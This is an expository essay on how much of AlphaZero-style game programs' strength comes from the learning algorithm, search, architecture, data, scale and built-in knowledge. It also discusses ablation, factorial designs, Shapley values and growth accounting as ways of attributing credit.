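# Where a learned system's capability comes from when its training method is generic

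## The question and the self-play training loop

AlphaZero, a program built by the AI company DeepMind, learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go by playing against itself. In each game it started from random play, with the rules but no human games to copy. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) reported in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* that it reached a superhuman level in all three games within 24 hours of training. In 100-game matches, it then beat Stockfish, a champion chess program, by 28 wins to none with 72 draws; Elmo, a champion shogi program, by 90 wins to 8 with 2 draws; and AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's earlier Go program, by 60 wins to 40.

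Chess programs had played better than any human for about twenty years by then, but AlphaZero surprised people because so little of it was written specifically for chess. Stockfish at that time relied on decades of hand-tuned chess knowledge: values for pieces and squares, rules about pawn structure and king safety, and a book of openings. AlphaZero had none of this, and DeepMind used the same learning procedure, the same network design and nearly the same settings for all three games. A procedure like that, which people can apply to many tasks with little change, is a *generic training method*. It contains almost nothing about how to play chess well, yet it produces a program that plays extremely well, which raises the question of where that ability comes from.

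There are six candidates, here called *ingredients*.

| Ingredient | What it covers | In AlphaZero's chess run |
|---|---|---|
| Learning algorithm | The rule that turns experience into changes in the network | Self-play, with search results and game results as the things to predict |
| Architecture | The design of the network before any training | A deep convolutional network, which applies the same small pattern detectors all over the board |
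| Search | Looking ahead through possible moves | 800 simulated lines of play for each move in training |
| Data | The examples the network learns from | Positions from 44 million self-play games |
| Scale | The amount of computation and the size of the network | 700,000 updates on 4,096 positions each; 5,000 specialised chips to generate games and 64 newer ones to train |
| Built-in knowledge | Whatever the designers supplied | The rules, inputs and outputs shaped like the board, a cap on game length |

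People usually credit the capability to the algorithm, but "the algorithm" can mean several things. In the narrow sense, it is only the learning rule, which specifies what the network should predict and how its weights (the adjustable numbers inside it) change when it predicts badly. A broader sense includes the search, because the search produces some of the targets for that rule. In an even broader sense, "the AlphaZero algorithm" can mean the network design, the search and the tuned settings together, at the scale DeepMind ran them.

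In *AlphaGo Zero*, DeepMind's announcement of that program, Silver and Hassabis (2017) list three differences from earlier versions of AlphaGo: the input was only the stones on the board, with no handcrafted features; one network replaced two; and the program no longer used fast random games to evaluate positions. They then credit "the algorithmic change" with making the system much more powerful. The learning procedure had changed, but so had the input, the network and the way positions were evaluated. Taken alone, the 100–0 win they report over an older AlphaGo is evidence for the combined effect of these changes, not for the effect of the learning procedure by itself.

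Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018), in *AlphaZero*, called the program "a single system", but DeepMind trained a separate network for each game. Plaat (2020), in the reinforcement learning textbook *Learning to Play*, points out that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well. The training procedure carries over from game to game, but the skill is in the weights, which have to be trained for each game.

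### The programs

AlphaGo was the first program to defeat a world champion at Go. One version beat the European champion Fan Hui in 2015, and a stronger one, AlphaGo Lee, beat Lee Sedol by 4 games to 1 in 2016. AlphaGo learned both from the moves of human experts and from self-play. Plaat attributes its success to DeepMind combining existing methods, refining them and getting them to work together, rather than to any single breakthrough.

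AlphaGo Zero no longer trained on human games. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues report in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* that it beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to 0 after three days of self-play. They also describe AlphaGo Master, which used AlphaGo Zero's network design, learning algorithm and search method but was first trained on human games and kept the handcrafted features. AlphaZero extended AlphaGo Zero's method to chess and shogi. It had to allow for draws, and it could not exploit board symmetry as AlphaGo Zero had, because pawns move in only one direction.

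AlphaZero's search uses the rules of the game to work out which position follows each imagined move. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, which searches without the rules. Instead, it searches inside a learned model, a network trained to predict directly what matters about the future. MuZero matched AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi, and also learned 57 Atari video games.

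KataGo is an open-source Go program. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, kept the AlphaZero process and added improvements, some general and some specific to Go. KataGo surpassed ELF OpenGo, Facebook's replication of DeepMind's work, with about a fiftieth of the computation. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes it as the strongest Go program then available to the public. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) still builds on the AlphaZero loop and takes KataGo as its closest practical precedent.

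Leela Chess Zero, or Lc0, is an open-source chess engine. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's page *Leela Chess Zero*, Stockfish co-author Gary Linscott started it by adapting the Go project Leela Zero, using AlphaZero's techniques and distributing the training over many machines.

The version of Stockfish that AlphaZero played in 2017 used the older method of adding up handcrafted features to evaluate a position. It examined 70 million positions a second, against AlphaZero's 80 thousand. *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes* (Ben-Moshe and Genesove, 2026) dates Stockfish's first neural-network evaluation to version 12, in September 2020. In the release notes for Stockfish 19, the developers report that they trained its network on hundreds of billions of positions, all rescored by a strong Leela network. Leela learned through self-play, so Stockfish, which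 now regularly wins the engine championships, is partly an indirect product of self-play.

### One cycle of training

AlphaGo Zero is the clearest example of the self-play training loop, and most later programs change only its details. The account below follows Silver and colleagues.

The network takes a board position $s$, the seven positions before it and the colour to move. It has two outputs, written $(p, v) = f_\theta(s)$, where $\theta$ is the network's weights. The *policy* $p$ gives a probability for playing at each of the 361 points on the board and for passing. The *value* $v$ is a number between −1 and +1 that estimates who will win, with +1 meaning a certain win for the player about to move.

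Before each move the program runs a *Monte Carlo tree search* (MCTS), which explores future moves selectively and does not try them all. The search builds a tree whose root is the current position and whose branches are moves. For every move $a$ from a position $s$, the tree stores the prior probability $P(s,a)$, which comes from the policy, a count $N(s,a)$ of how often the search has gone that way, and the average value $Q(s,a)$ of the positions it has reached by doing so. Each simulation starts at the root and keeps taking the move with the highest $Q + U$, where

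$$U(s,a) = c_{\text{puct}}\, P(s,a)\, \frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1 + N(s,a)}.$$

This selection rule is called PUCT. $Q$ favours moves that have done well so far. $U$ is a bonus for moves to which the policy gives a high probability and which the search has rarely tried. The bonus shrinks with each visit to a move and grows slowly with visits to the other moves, and the constant $c_{\text{puct}}$ scales it. When a simulation reaches a position not yet in the tree, the network evaluates it once. The new policy supplies priors for the moves from that position, and the value goes back up the path to update every $N$ and $Q$. AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 such simulations for each move, in about 0.4 seconds.

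The visit counts are what the search produces. They become a new set of move probabilities,

$$\pi_a \propto N(s,a)^{1/\tau},$$

where the temperature $\tau$ controls how sharply the most-visited move stands out. During the first 30 moves of a self-play game $\tau$ is 1, so the program picks moves in proportion to their visits and the games vary. After that it plays the most-visited move. The program also mixes random noise into the priors at the root, with a weight of a quarter, to give unlikely moves some chance of a look.

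At the end of the game the rules determine the winner. Every position from the game then goes into storage with two targets attached: the search probabilities $\pi$, and the result $z$, which is +1 if the player to move at that point went on to win and −1 if not. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \pi^\top \log p + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2.$$

The first term penalises a predicted value that is far from the actual result, and the second penalises a policy that differs from the search's probabilities. The last term keeps the weights small, which makes the network less likely to memorise individual games. The network trains on batches of 2,048 positions drawn at random from the latest 500,000 games.

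The new weights then guide the searches in the next games. In AlphaGo Zero, a new version replaced the current best in generating games only if it beat it in more than 55% of 400 test games. Its three-day run generated 4.9 million self-play games. AlphaZero dropped the test and continually updated a single network.

Silver and colleagues present the loop as a form of *policy iteration*, a classic scheme that alternates between evaluating a way of playing and improving it. Search improves the policy because its probabilities usually pick stronger moves than the policy alone, and the results of the games are used to evaluate it. The weights start out random and neither output carries any knowledge of Go, so the only outside correction comes from the rules, which determine who won.

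Search thus generates the targets during training and chooses the moves during a match. Using search to choose moves after training has ended is called *test-time search*. A program can also skip this search and play the move with the highest $p$. A program that plays this way is called a *raw network*, and in Go it is far weaker than the same network with search.

### A position followed through the cycle

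Suppose a position has three legal moves, A, B and C, and the network's policy gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The network alone would play A. The value of the position is $v = 0.1$, close to even. These numbers and the ones that follow are invented.

Suppose also that, for the player choosing the move, the position right after A evaluates to +0.2, but the opponent has a strong reply that leads to a position evaluated at −0.4. Every position that the search reaches through B evaluates to +0.4. The example uses $c_{\text{puct}} = 1$, omits the noise, and starts untried moves at $Q = 0$, which is AlphaZero's convention according to Lc0's *Alphazero Primer*. With no visits yet, all three moves tie, and the example breaks the tie in favour of the highest prior.

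| Simulation | $Q+U$ for A | $Q+U$ for B | $Q+U$ for C | Move taken | Value returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | A | +0.2 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.10 | A | −0.4 |
| 3 | 0.18 | 0.42 | 0.14 | B | +0.4 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.66 | 0.17 | B | +0.4 |
| 7 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.24 | B | +0.4 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.30 | B | +0.4 |

The second simulation goes one move deeper under A and reaches the strong reply, so A's average drops from 0.2 to −0.1. The third through tenth simulations all go to B. A's bonus keeps growing in the meantime, and an eleventh simulation would return to A. After ten simulations the counts are 2, 8 and 0, so with $\tau = 1$ the search probabilities are $\pi = (0.2, 0.8, 0)$, which favor B over A, the network's first choice.

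Suppose the program plays B and wins, so $z = +1$. Ignoring the small term for the weights, the loss on this position is $(1 - 0.1)^2 = 0.81$ for the value plus $-(0.2\log 0.6 + 0.8\log 0.3) \approx 1.07$ for the policy, which totals 1.88. A training step changes the weights to raise B's probability, lower A's and C's, and increase the value. If the outputs move to $p = (0.45, 0.5, 0.05)$ and $v = 0.3$, the loss falls to about 1.20. The network would now choose B without any search, and the next search of this position starts with B.

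A real step is much smaller and averages over thousands of positions, which is necessary because $z$ is a crude signal. If the program had played B and then blundered forty moves later, the same position would have been stored with $z = -1$. Wu describes value training as short of data because a whole game yields only one noisy win-or-loss result.

It is hard to say which part of the program found B. The network's policy favored A, but the same network also produced the −0.4 that counted against A, and it did so only because the search had it evaluate the position after the reply. If the network had given every continuation the same value, the search would not have found B. Wu notes that under PUCT, visits end up roughly proportional to the priors when all the values are equal, so the training target would have been roughly the network's own policy.

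### Elo ratings

Most comparisons between these programs, and between versions of one program, use *Elo* ratings. A win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0, and the expected score of player A against player B depends only on the difference between their ratings:

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R_A - R_B)/400}}.$$

Players with equal ratings each have an expected score of 0.5. A gap of 200 points gives the stronger player about 0.76, and a gap of 400 gives about 0.91, or odds of ten to one. Each further 400 points multiplies the odds by ten. AlphaZero scored 0.91 against Elmo, with 90 wins and 2 draws in 100 games, which corresponds to a gap of about 400 points.

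The formula predicts well enough to be useful. Silver and colleagues used a tournament at five seconds a move to rate a larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, at 5,185 and AlphaGo Master at 4,858. The 327-point gap implies an expected score of 0.87 for AlphaGo Zero. In a separate 100-game match between the two, with two hours each, AlphaGo Zero won 89 games.

These ratings don't measure amounts of skill, because the zero point of the scale is arbitrary, as Ben-Moshe and Genesove explain. Master's rating of 4,858 is 94% of AlphaGo Zero's 5,185, but subtracting 4,000 from every rating lowers that figure to 72% without changing any of the predictions. Similarly, a change that adds 300 points to a program's rating multiplies its odds against a given opponent by about 5.6, but it can't be credited with a share of the program's total skill, because the scale defines no such total. Ratings also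 don't show progress that all players make equally, since the differences between them stay the same.

Ratings also depend on who played whom. *Impartial Games* (2022), which trained AlphaZero-style players on the game of Nim, notes that self-play ratings are relative to the pool of players that training produced. Silver and colleagues found that self-play alone made AlphaGo's ratings unrealistically high, and added the matches against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol to tie the scale to human players.

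Draws also make an Elo point in chess hard to compare with one in Go, where draws are rare. Scientific American reported that in a longer match with Stockfish, AlphaZero won 155 of 1,000 games and lost 6. It won about 26 times as often as it lost, but it drew the other 839 games, so its score was 0.57, which corresponds to a lead of only about 50 Elo points.

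## How researchers measure what each ingredient contributes

Elo ratings compare whole programs. To measure what one ingredient contributes, researchers need two systems that differ only in that ingredient, and such pairs rarely exist. AlphaGo Lee and AlphaGo Zero, for instance, differ in several ingredients. Researchers therefore have to build the missing systems or estimate what they would have scored.

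### Removing and swapping parts

In an *ablation*, researchers remove one ingredient, keep the others and measure how far performance falls. They can ablate test-time search by letting a trained program play with its raw network alone, which takes very little compute because the weights stay the same. Removing something from training takes more compute because it requires a new training run, as in Wu's ablations of KataGo's improvements. Search matters in both training and play, so researchers who studied planning in MuZero varied it separately in each.

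*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a methods guide for engineers, describes two ways to measure what each component contributes. Leave-one-out starts from the full system and removes one component at a time. Add-one-in starts from a baseline and adds the components one after another. Results from either method hold for the benchmark used and may not carry over to another. Removing either of two components may do no harm even when the system needs one of them, because each can make up for the loss of the other.

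Some ingredients can't be removed, because a network must have some architecture and some rule for changing its weights. Researchers can only substitute another version and keep the rest the same, so the measured effect is always relative to the replacement.

Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT Solving*, ran a substitution experiment on SAT solvers, programs that work out whether a logical formula can be true. They ran solvers from 1996 to 2003 on a 2019 computer, and solvers from 2016 to 2019 on a 1999 computer with a Pentium III processor, giving each solver 900 seconds per problem. The two combinations solved similar numbers of problems, which suggests that better software had helped about as much as better hardware. To tell whether new software gains more from new hardware than old software does, researchers also need results for the old solvers on the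 old computer and the new solvers on the new one.

### Trying every combination

A *factorial design* includes all the combinations. Suppose a system has two optional ingredients, A and B, and gets these invented scores:

| | Without B | With B |
|---|---|---|
| **Without A** | 10 | 30 |
| **With A** | 20 | 100 |

Together, A and B raise the score by 90 points. Removing A from the full system lowers the score by 70, and removing B lowers it by 80. Those losses add up to 150, more than the whole gain. Adding A alone to the baseline raises the score by only 10, and adding B alone raises it by 20, which leaves 60 points of the gain unexplained.

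Nobody has measured anything wrongly here. The missing 60 points appear only when both ingredients are present, so removing either one loses all of them and adding either one alone gains none. This is an *interaction*: the effect of one ingredient depends on whether the other is there. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) defines its size as the actual result minus the result predicted by adding up the separate effects:

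$$I = 100 - (10 + 10 + 20) = 60.$$

An add-one-in series hides the interaction between ingredients because it credits all of it to whichever one is added last. B seems to be worth 80 if researchers add it after A, but only 20 if they add it first.

The drawback of a factorial design is that it requires training many systems. With $k$ ingredients that are each either present or absent, there are $2^k$ combinations, so the six ingredients in the previous section would need 64 systems, before any repeats to average out luck. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) started from a smaller design for four components, which uses eight of the 16 combinations. This design separates the effect of each component from all the two-way interactions, but it can't fully separate those interactions from one another. For example, it can't distinguish an interaction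 between the first two components from one between the other two.

A factorial experiment on real learning algorithms shows how much the missing combinations can matter. PPO and TRPO are two methods of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. PPO is the newer one, and people generally credited its better results to the different way it limits each training step. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, noticed that the standard PPO code also contained nine minor-looking additions, such as rescaling the rewards and lowering the learning rate over time. They trained both methods with and without such additions, using at least 80 runs for each estimate. These are the average rewards for controlling a simulated humanoid body:

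| | TRPO step | PPO step |
|---|---|---|
| **Without the additions** | 586 | 674 |
| **With the additions** | 1,030 | 806 |

Standard PPO beats standard TRPO by 220 points, 806 to 586. The PPO step scores 88 points higher than the TRPO step without the additions, but 224 points lower with them. The usual comparison, between the top left and bottom right of the table, cannot show this reversal. Some of the 224 points may come from tuning, because Engstrom and colleagues searched for the best set of additions for TRPO but kept the standard set for PPO.

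The size of an interaction also depends on the units used for the score. If the system with both A and B had scored 60 instead of 100, the interaction would be 20 points if we expect the effects to add, but zero if we expect them to multiply, because A doubles the score, B triples it and the two together multiply it by six. A reversal like the one in the humanoid task would remain under any change of units that keeps the scores in the same order.

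### Dividing the gain

People who want a single number for each ingredient often use the *Shapley value*, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1951 as a way to divide a joint gain among partners. An ingredient's share is what it adds when it joins, averaged over every order in which the ingredients could join:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n - |S| - 1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

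Here $N$ is the set of all $n$ ingredients, and $v(S)$ is the score of a system that has only the ingredients in $S$. The bracket is what ingredient $i$ adds to that system. The fraction in front is the proportion of all orders in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. With two ingredients there are two orders, and each has a weight of one half:

$$\phi_A = \tfrac{1}{2}(20 - 10) + \tfrac{1}{2}(100 - 30) = 40,$$

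$$\phi_B = \tfrac{1}{2}(30 - 10) + \tfrac{1}{2}(100 - 20) = 50.$$

Each ingredient gets the gain it produces alone plus half of the 60-point interaction. The shares add up to 90, the whole gain, as Shapley shares always do. The Shapley rule also gives nothing to an ingredient that never changes the score, and equal shares to two that are interchangeable. It is the only rule that has these three properties and also meets a fourth condition, that when the scores from two separate problems are added together, each ingredient's share is the sum of its shares in the two problems.

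So the Shapley value divides the credit among the ingredients, but it doesn't show what causes the score. A's share in the example is 40, yet no single addition or removal changes the score by 40. A quite different system, scoring 10 with neither ingredient, 50 with A alone, 60 with B alone and 100 with both, would have the same shares, but in that system adding A raises the score by 40 whether or not B is present. Someone who knew only the shares couldn't tell whether removing A would lower the score by 40 points or 70.

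The shares also depend on how researchers list the ingredients. Suppose B consists of two halves that do nothing unless both are present. If the halves count as separate ingredients, each gets 30, and A's share drops from 40 to 30, even though the original systems' scores haven't changed. This matters for lists like the one in the previous section, where "architecture" could reasonably count as one ingredient or as five.

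For Engstrom and colleagues' humanoid scores, the formula gives the additions 288 points and the PPO step −68, which sum to PPO's 220-point lead. But the −68 is an average of +88 and −224, and those two numbers are much more useful to anyone deciding which step to use.

### Lewontin's argument

In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (1974), the geneticist Richard Lewontin argued that it is a mistake to ask how much of a human trait comes from genes and how much from the environment. If two men lay bricks to build a wall, he wrote, we can measure their contributions by counting each man's bricks. But if one man mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, comparing the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks makes no sense. For the same reason, the question of how many inches of a man's height come from his genes has no answer.

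Scientists usually get around this by asking how much of the *difference* in height between people goes with differences in their genes. Lewontin argued that this is a different question, and that its answer applies only to the population studied, because it depends on which genes and environments are common there. Imagine two genetic types of a plant, one of which grows better in the cold and the other in the heat. In a population that lives mostly in the cold, genes seem to have a strong effect of their own, and the interaction between genes and temperature seems small. Over the full range of temperatures, the two types might do equally well on average, and the interaction would be large. In measurements of fruit fly larvae at three temperatures, many of the genetic types changed rank in survival as the temperature changed.

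Lewontin allowed one exception, for cases where the effects add up, so that each cause makes the same difference whatever the state of the others. A result found in one range of conditions then holds in others too. But researchers can't show that effects add up just by finding a small interaction, if they tested only a narrow range of conditions, because a narrow range tends to hide interactions.

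Lewontin wanted instead the *norm of reaction*, a table giving the outcome for each combination of genes and environment. The four scores in the example above are a table of this kind. On this view, the question of how much of the 100 is due to A may have no general answer, but we can say that A adds 70 when B is present. The argument also applies to the Shapley value. *Diversity and its causes*, a later discussion of Lewontin's work, raises the question of which mix of genotypes and environments an analysis should use: a uniform one, one that suits the researcher's interests, or the one that history produced. A Shapley calculation makes a similar choice by giving every order the same weight, including orders in which nobody would build the system.

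Taylor (2006), in *"The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes" Revisited*, criticises Lewontin's examples for blurring the effect of belonging to a group with the effect of a measurable factor. Even when a plant variety is known to grow taller in one place, it is hard to identify the genes and soil conditions responsible. Machine learning researchers can isolate causes more easily because they set most ingredients directly, but they have the same difficulty with an ingredient as broad as "the architecture". Showing that one network design outperforms another doesn't identify which feature is responsible.

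I think local answers are usually enough for engineering decisions. Someone deciding whether to keep A in a working system needs the figure of 70, and doesn't need to know what A would do in a system that nobody plans to build. This is consistent with Lewontin's argument. But people also make general claims, such as that AlphaZero's strength comes mostly from its algorithm, and an ablation of one system at one scale can't support a claim that broad.

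### Converting gains into compute

Ablations on different tasks give results in different units, and it isn't obvious how to compare ten points on a mathematics test with a hundred Elo. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) proposes *compute*, the amount of calculation used, as a common unit. Researchers train a model with compute $C$ and measure its performance before and after adding the improvement. They then estimate the compute $C'$ that the model would have needed to do as well without the improvement. The *compute-equivalent gain* is $C'/C$. If an improvement helps as much as training with five times the compute, its gain is 5.

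Davidson and colleagues give an example involving mathematical word problems. A language model with 6 billion parameters (weights) wrote 100 solutions to each problem, and a second trained model picked the best. This did better than a model with 175 billion parameters that answered directly. They estimate that the larger model took 26 times as much compute to train, so the gain is equivalent to increasing training compute more than 26 times. However, they also estimate that answering each question this way takes 200 times as much compute as having the smaller model answer directly, which a measure based on training compute leaves out.

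Because these gains are factors, people often multiply them. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested whether that works by changing the parts of a small language model one at a time and then together. The separate gains multiplied to 21.7, but making all the changes together gave a gain of only 7.9. They compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car. The engine might run worse there than in the Model T because the other parts don't fit it, so the swap would exaggerate how much engines have improved. The size of the gap is uncertain. For four of the changes, the product was 3.55 and the combined gain was 1.33, but the combined gain rises to 2.7 when individual training runs are compared instead of fitted curves.

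### Growth accounting

The experiments are often too expensive to run, so researchers have only the record of past systems. They can analyse it with *growth accounting*, a method from economics. Economists subtract the growth that labour and capital explain and call the remainder productivity. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a version for AI, in which capability equals the quality of the algorithms times training compute. If an index of capability rises 100-fold while compute rises 20-fold, the remaining factor of 5 counts as algorithmic progress.

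Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, used a more detailed formula. They began with a *scaling law*, a fitted formula that relates performance to compute, network size or data, and added the passage of time:

$$L = E + \frac{k_N}{N_{\text{eff}}^{\alpha}} + \frac{k_D}{D_{\text{eff}}^{\beta}}, \qquad N_{\text{eff}} = N e^{a(Y - Y_0)}, \qquad D_{\text{eff}} = D e^{b(Y - Y_0)}.$$

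$L$ is the model's prediction error, $N$ its number of parameters, $D$ the amount of training data and $Y$ the year. $E$ is the error that would remain at any scale. The rates $a$ and $b$ set how much more a parameter or a piece of data counts each year. In this method, algorithmic progress means that yearly improvement. The other constants come from fitting the formula to past models.

In this approach, no experiment holds anything fixed. In the earlier example, the historical record might include only the 10 and the 100, and researchers would have to estimate the 20 and the 30 from the formula. Ho and colleagues point out that the effects of better algorithms and larger scale are hard to separate because both arrived at the same time. The remainder also includes improvements in data quality, and researchers can't reliably use it to tell which innovation helped.

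The simple formula also assumes that an algorithmic improvement adds the same amount of capability at every compute budget. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) explains that if this assumption fails, the gain may be much larger at big budgets. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes an extreme case in which better algorithms bring no gain until there is enough compute to use them. Growth accounting would then count the gain as algorithmic progress, even though it depended on the growth of compute.

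Researchers sometimes use Shapley values to turn the fitted formula into a percentage of credit for each ingredient. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) did this for image classifiers in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*. They gave algorithms 70.6% of the credit for the progress from AlexNet to ResNeXt-101, and 24.9% for the progress from ResNeXt-101 to a later system, BiT-L. The percentage depends on which two systems are compared, so it means little without their names.

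### Baselines, scale and ceilings

Even a direct comparison can mislead if one side has been tuned more carefully than the other. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) studied optimizers, the rules that adjust a network's weights during training. Many papers had reported new optimizers that trained language models up to twice as fast as AdamW, the standard one. Wen and colleagues found that changing one setting, the learning rate, in a widely used AdamW recipe could double training speed. None of the alternatives was more than 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW.

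Two optimizers can need different settings to perform at their best, so giving them identical settings doesn't make the comparison fair. Weight decay, for example, worked best at about 0.6 for Lion and about 0.1 for AdamW. "Keeping everything else fixed" can therefore mean using the same numbers or tuning each optimizer equally well, and the two approaches can rank the optimizers differently. The time of measurement also matters, because the ranking sometimes changed during training.

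The advantage of the best new optimizers shrank with model size, from 1.4 times at 0.1 billion parameters to 1.1 times at 1.2 billion. Other gains grow, as Gundlach and colleagues found when they compared the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, with the older LSTM. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach a modest level of text prediction and 29 times less to reach a stricter one. All their networks had fewer than 30 million parameters, so any figure for a large model is an extrapolation.

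When a gain changes with scale, the choice of reference system can determine whether there seems to be any progress. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of transformers that all use the same efficient variant of the design, each trained with more compute than the last. The efficiency of the series grows by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but it doesn't grow when measured against ordinary transformers, because the same models are always about twice as efficient as those.

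Scores can also reach a ceiling. A program that improves from 99 points in 100 games to 99.5 gains about 120 Elo, while one that improves from 50 to 50.5 gains less than 4. An ablation that reports only the percentage of points would make the two improvements look equal. In a short match, the difference between 99 and 99.5 could also easily be luck, so a stronger opponent gives a better measurement.

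A plateau makes an improvement look enormous when it is measured as a compute-equivalent gain, which is how much more training compute the unimproved system would need to match it. If more training barely helps that system, matching even a small improvement would take a huge amount of compute, and if more training doesn't help at all, the gain is undefined. Davidson and colleagues ran into this problem with Minerva, a language model with extra training on scientific and mathematical text. Using a simple fitted curve, they estimated that the extra training, combined with a vote among many answers, was equivalent to 6 times the compute on one set of school mathematics problems and 1,200,000 times on a harder set. They considered some of these estimates implausibly high and suspected that the curve didn't describe how performance grows with compute.

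## What human designers build into a general method

Researchers can only ablate an ingredient they have noticed, and built-in knowledge is easy to miss. AlphaGo Zero is a good first case because Silver and colleagues claimed it learned *tabula rasa*, from a blank slate, and also listed in their Methods section the knowledge they had built into it.

### What DeepMind gave AlphaGo Zero

The list has four items:

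- The rules of Go. The search uses them to find the legal moves, to work out the position after each imagined move, and to score any line of play that reaches the end of the game. A game ends when both players pass, or after 722 moves.
- A scoring system. Human ways of scoring Go aren't well defined if play stops before the players have settled the borders of their territories, so DeepMind used Tromp–Taylor scoring in training. Official matches still used Chinese rules.
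- The shape of the board. The input is a 19 × 19 image, which matches the network to the grid.
- The symmetries of the board. Rotating or reflecting a Go position doesn't change who is winning, so DeepMind added the rotated and reflected copies to the training data. The search also turned positions at random before the network evaluated them. Swapping the colours changes nothing except the compensation White gets for moving second, so the input always shows the board from the side of the player to move.

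DeepMind left out of AlphaGo Zero much of the Go knowledge that earlier programs had. For example, all previous Go programs excluded moves that filled in their own eyes, the enclosed empty points that keep a group of stones alive. AlphaGo Zero could make those moves and had to learn when not to.

However, Silver and colleagues list only what someone would have to replace to make the program learn a different game of the same kind. The list omits tree search because it would stay. It also omits the convolutional network, which they took from image recognition and whose training settings they chose accordingly. The kind of game is missing too, although the method best suits games in which two players take turns, see everything and gain only at each other's expense. The list therefore shows how little AlphaGo Zero depends on Go in particular, but it leaves out other things that people contributed.

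The built-in game rules were important because they gave DeepMind a perfect simulator, which let it generate as many correctly scored games as its computers could play. Most problems outside board games have no comparable simulator.

### What AlphaZero and MuZero dropped

| Step | Dropped | Kept | Added or changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero to AlphaZero | Rotations and reflections; tuning for each game | Rules in the search, grid-shaped input, tree search, convolutional network | Inputs for castling, repetition and captured pieces; noise scaled to the number of legal moves |
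| AlphaZero to MuZero | Rules in the search | Tree search, convolutional network, real games under the real rules | A learned model; rewards during play; separate settings for Atari |

AlphaGo Zero used the fact that Go's rules stay the same when the board is rotated or reflected. Silver and colleagues stopped using these symmetries in AlphaZero, even for Go. AlphaZero still beat the version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days, so a program can reach that level without them. But the match doesn't show how much the symmetries had helped, because AlphaZero trained on 21 million games of Go and AlphaGo Zero on 4.9 million.

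AlphaZero also depended on earlier human tuning. DeepMind did not tune its search separately for each game, but, as Plaat notes, reused the settings it had already optimised for Go in AlphaGo Zero. The one exception was the random noise at the root of the search, which DeepMind set to 0.3 in chess, 0.15 in shogi and 0.03 in Go, according to the number of legal moves in a typical position.

Chess and shogi required more built-in knowledge than Go in some respects. The input for Go is a stack of 17 grids, while chess needs 119 and shogi 362, partly because their rules depend on things that a picture of the pieces doesn't show, such as whether a chess player may still castle. The designers also arranged the outputs for chess as 73 grids, sorted into queen-like moves, knight moves and promotions to lesser pieces. In a rare direct test of one item of built-in knowledge, they replaced this arrangement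 with a plain list of moves. Training was slightly slower, but the final result was almost identical.

Schrittwieser and colleagues replaced the rules in MuZero's search with a learned function that predicts the next internal state and any reward from the current internal state and an imagined move. The internal state doesn't have to resemble the board. The actual games still followed the real rules, which determined the positions and results that MuZero learned from.

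To make the method cover Atari games as well as board games, its designers had to extend it to handle a single player, points scored during a game, and games too long for the program to wait until the end to judge a move. They also chose some settings by hand for each kind of game. The program runs 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari, and it uses a different formula in each to penalise errors in predicted values.

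### Marcus's argument about innateness

The psychologist Gary Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, objected to the phrase *tabula rasa*. He writes

$$\text{cognition} = f(a, r, k, e),$$

where $a$ stands for built-in algorithms, $r$ for built-in ways of representing things, $k$ for built-in knowledge and $e$ for experience. In a true blank slate, $r$ and $k$ would be zero, and $a$ would be little more than a rule for adjusting weights. His argument then goes roughly like this:

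1. AlphaGo Zero did not learn tree search. Its programmers put it in, so neither $a$ nor $r$ is zero.
2. They also put in convolution, which amounts to assuming that a pattern of stones means much the same wherever it appears on the board.
3. DeepMind's 2015 program for Atari games had less built in. It had no rules, no symmetries and no tree search, only the pixels, the score and the possible joystick moves.
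4. The Atari program probably could not have learned Go to the same level, so AlphaGo Zero owes part of its strength to the extra structure.

The first two premises are true, and Silver and colleagues describe both parts openly. They differ from Marcus over these premises because they count what is specific to Go, while he counts everything the program didn't learn. Marcus recognises that no learner is a blank slate on his count. He cites the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no learning algorithm is best for every problem, as a reason why $a$ can never be zero.

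The fourth premise is weaker. Marcus suspects that DeepMind tried the Atari program on Go and didn't report the failure, but he has no evidence for this. Even if it did fail, the Atari and Go programs also differ in their learning rules and in how much computation they used, so the failure wouldn't show which missing part caused it. A lack of convolution couldn't be the cause, because the Atari program had that too.

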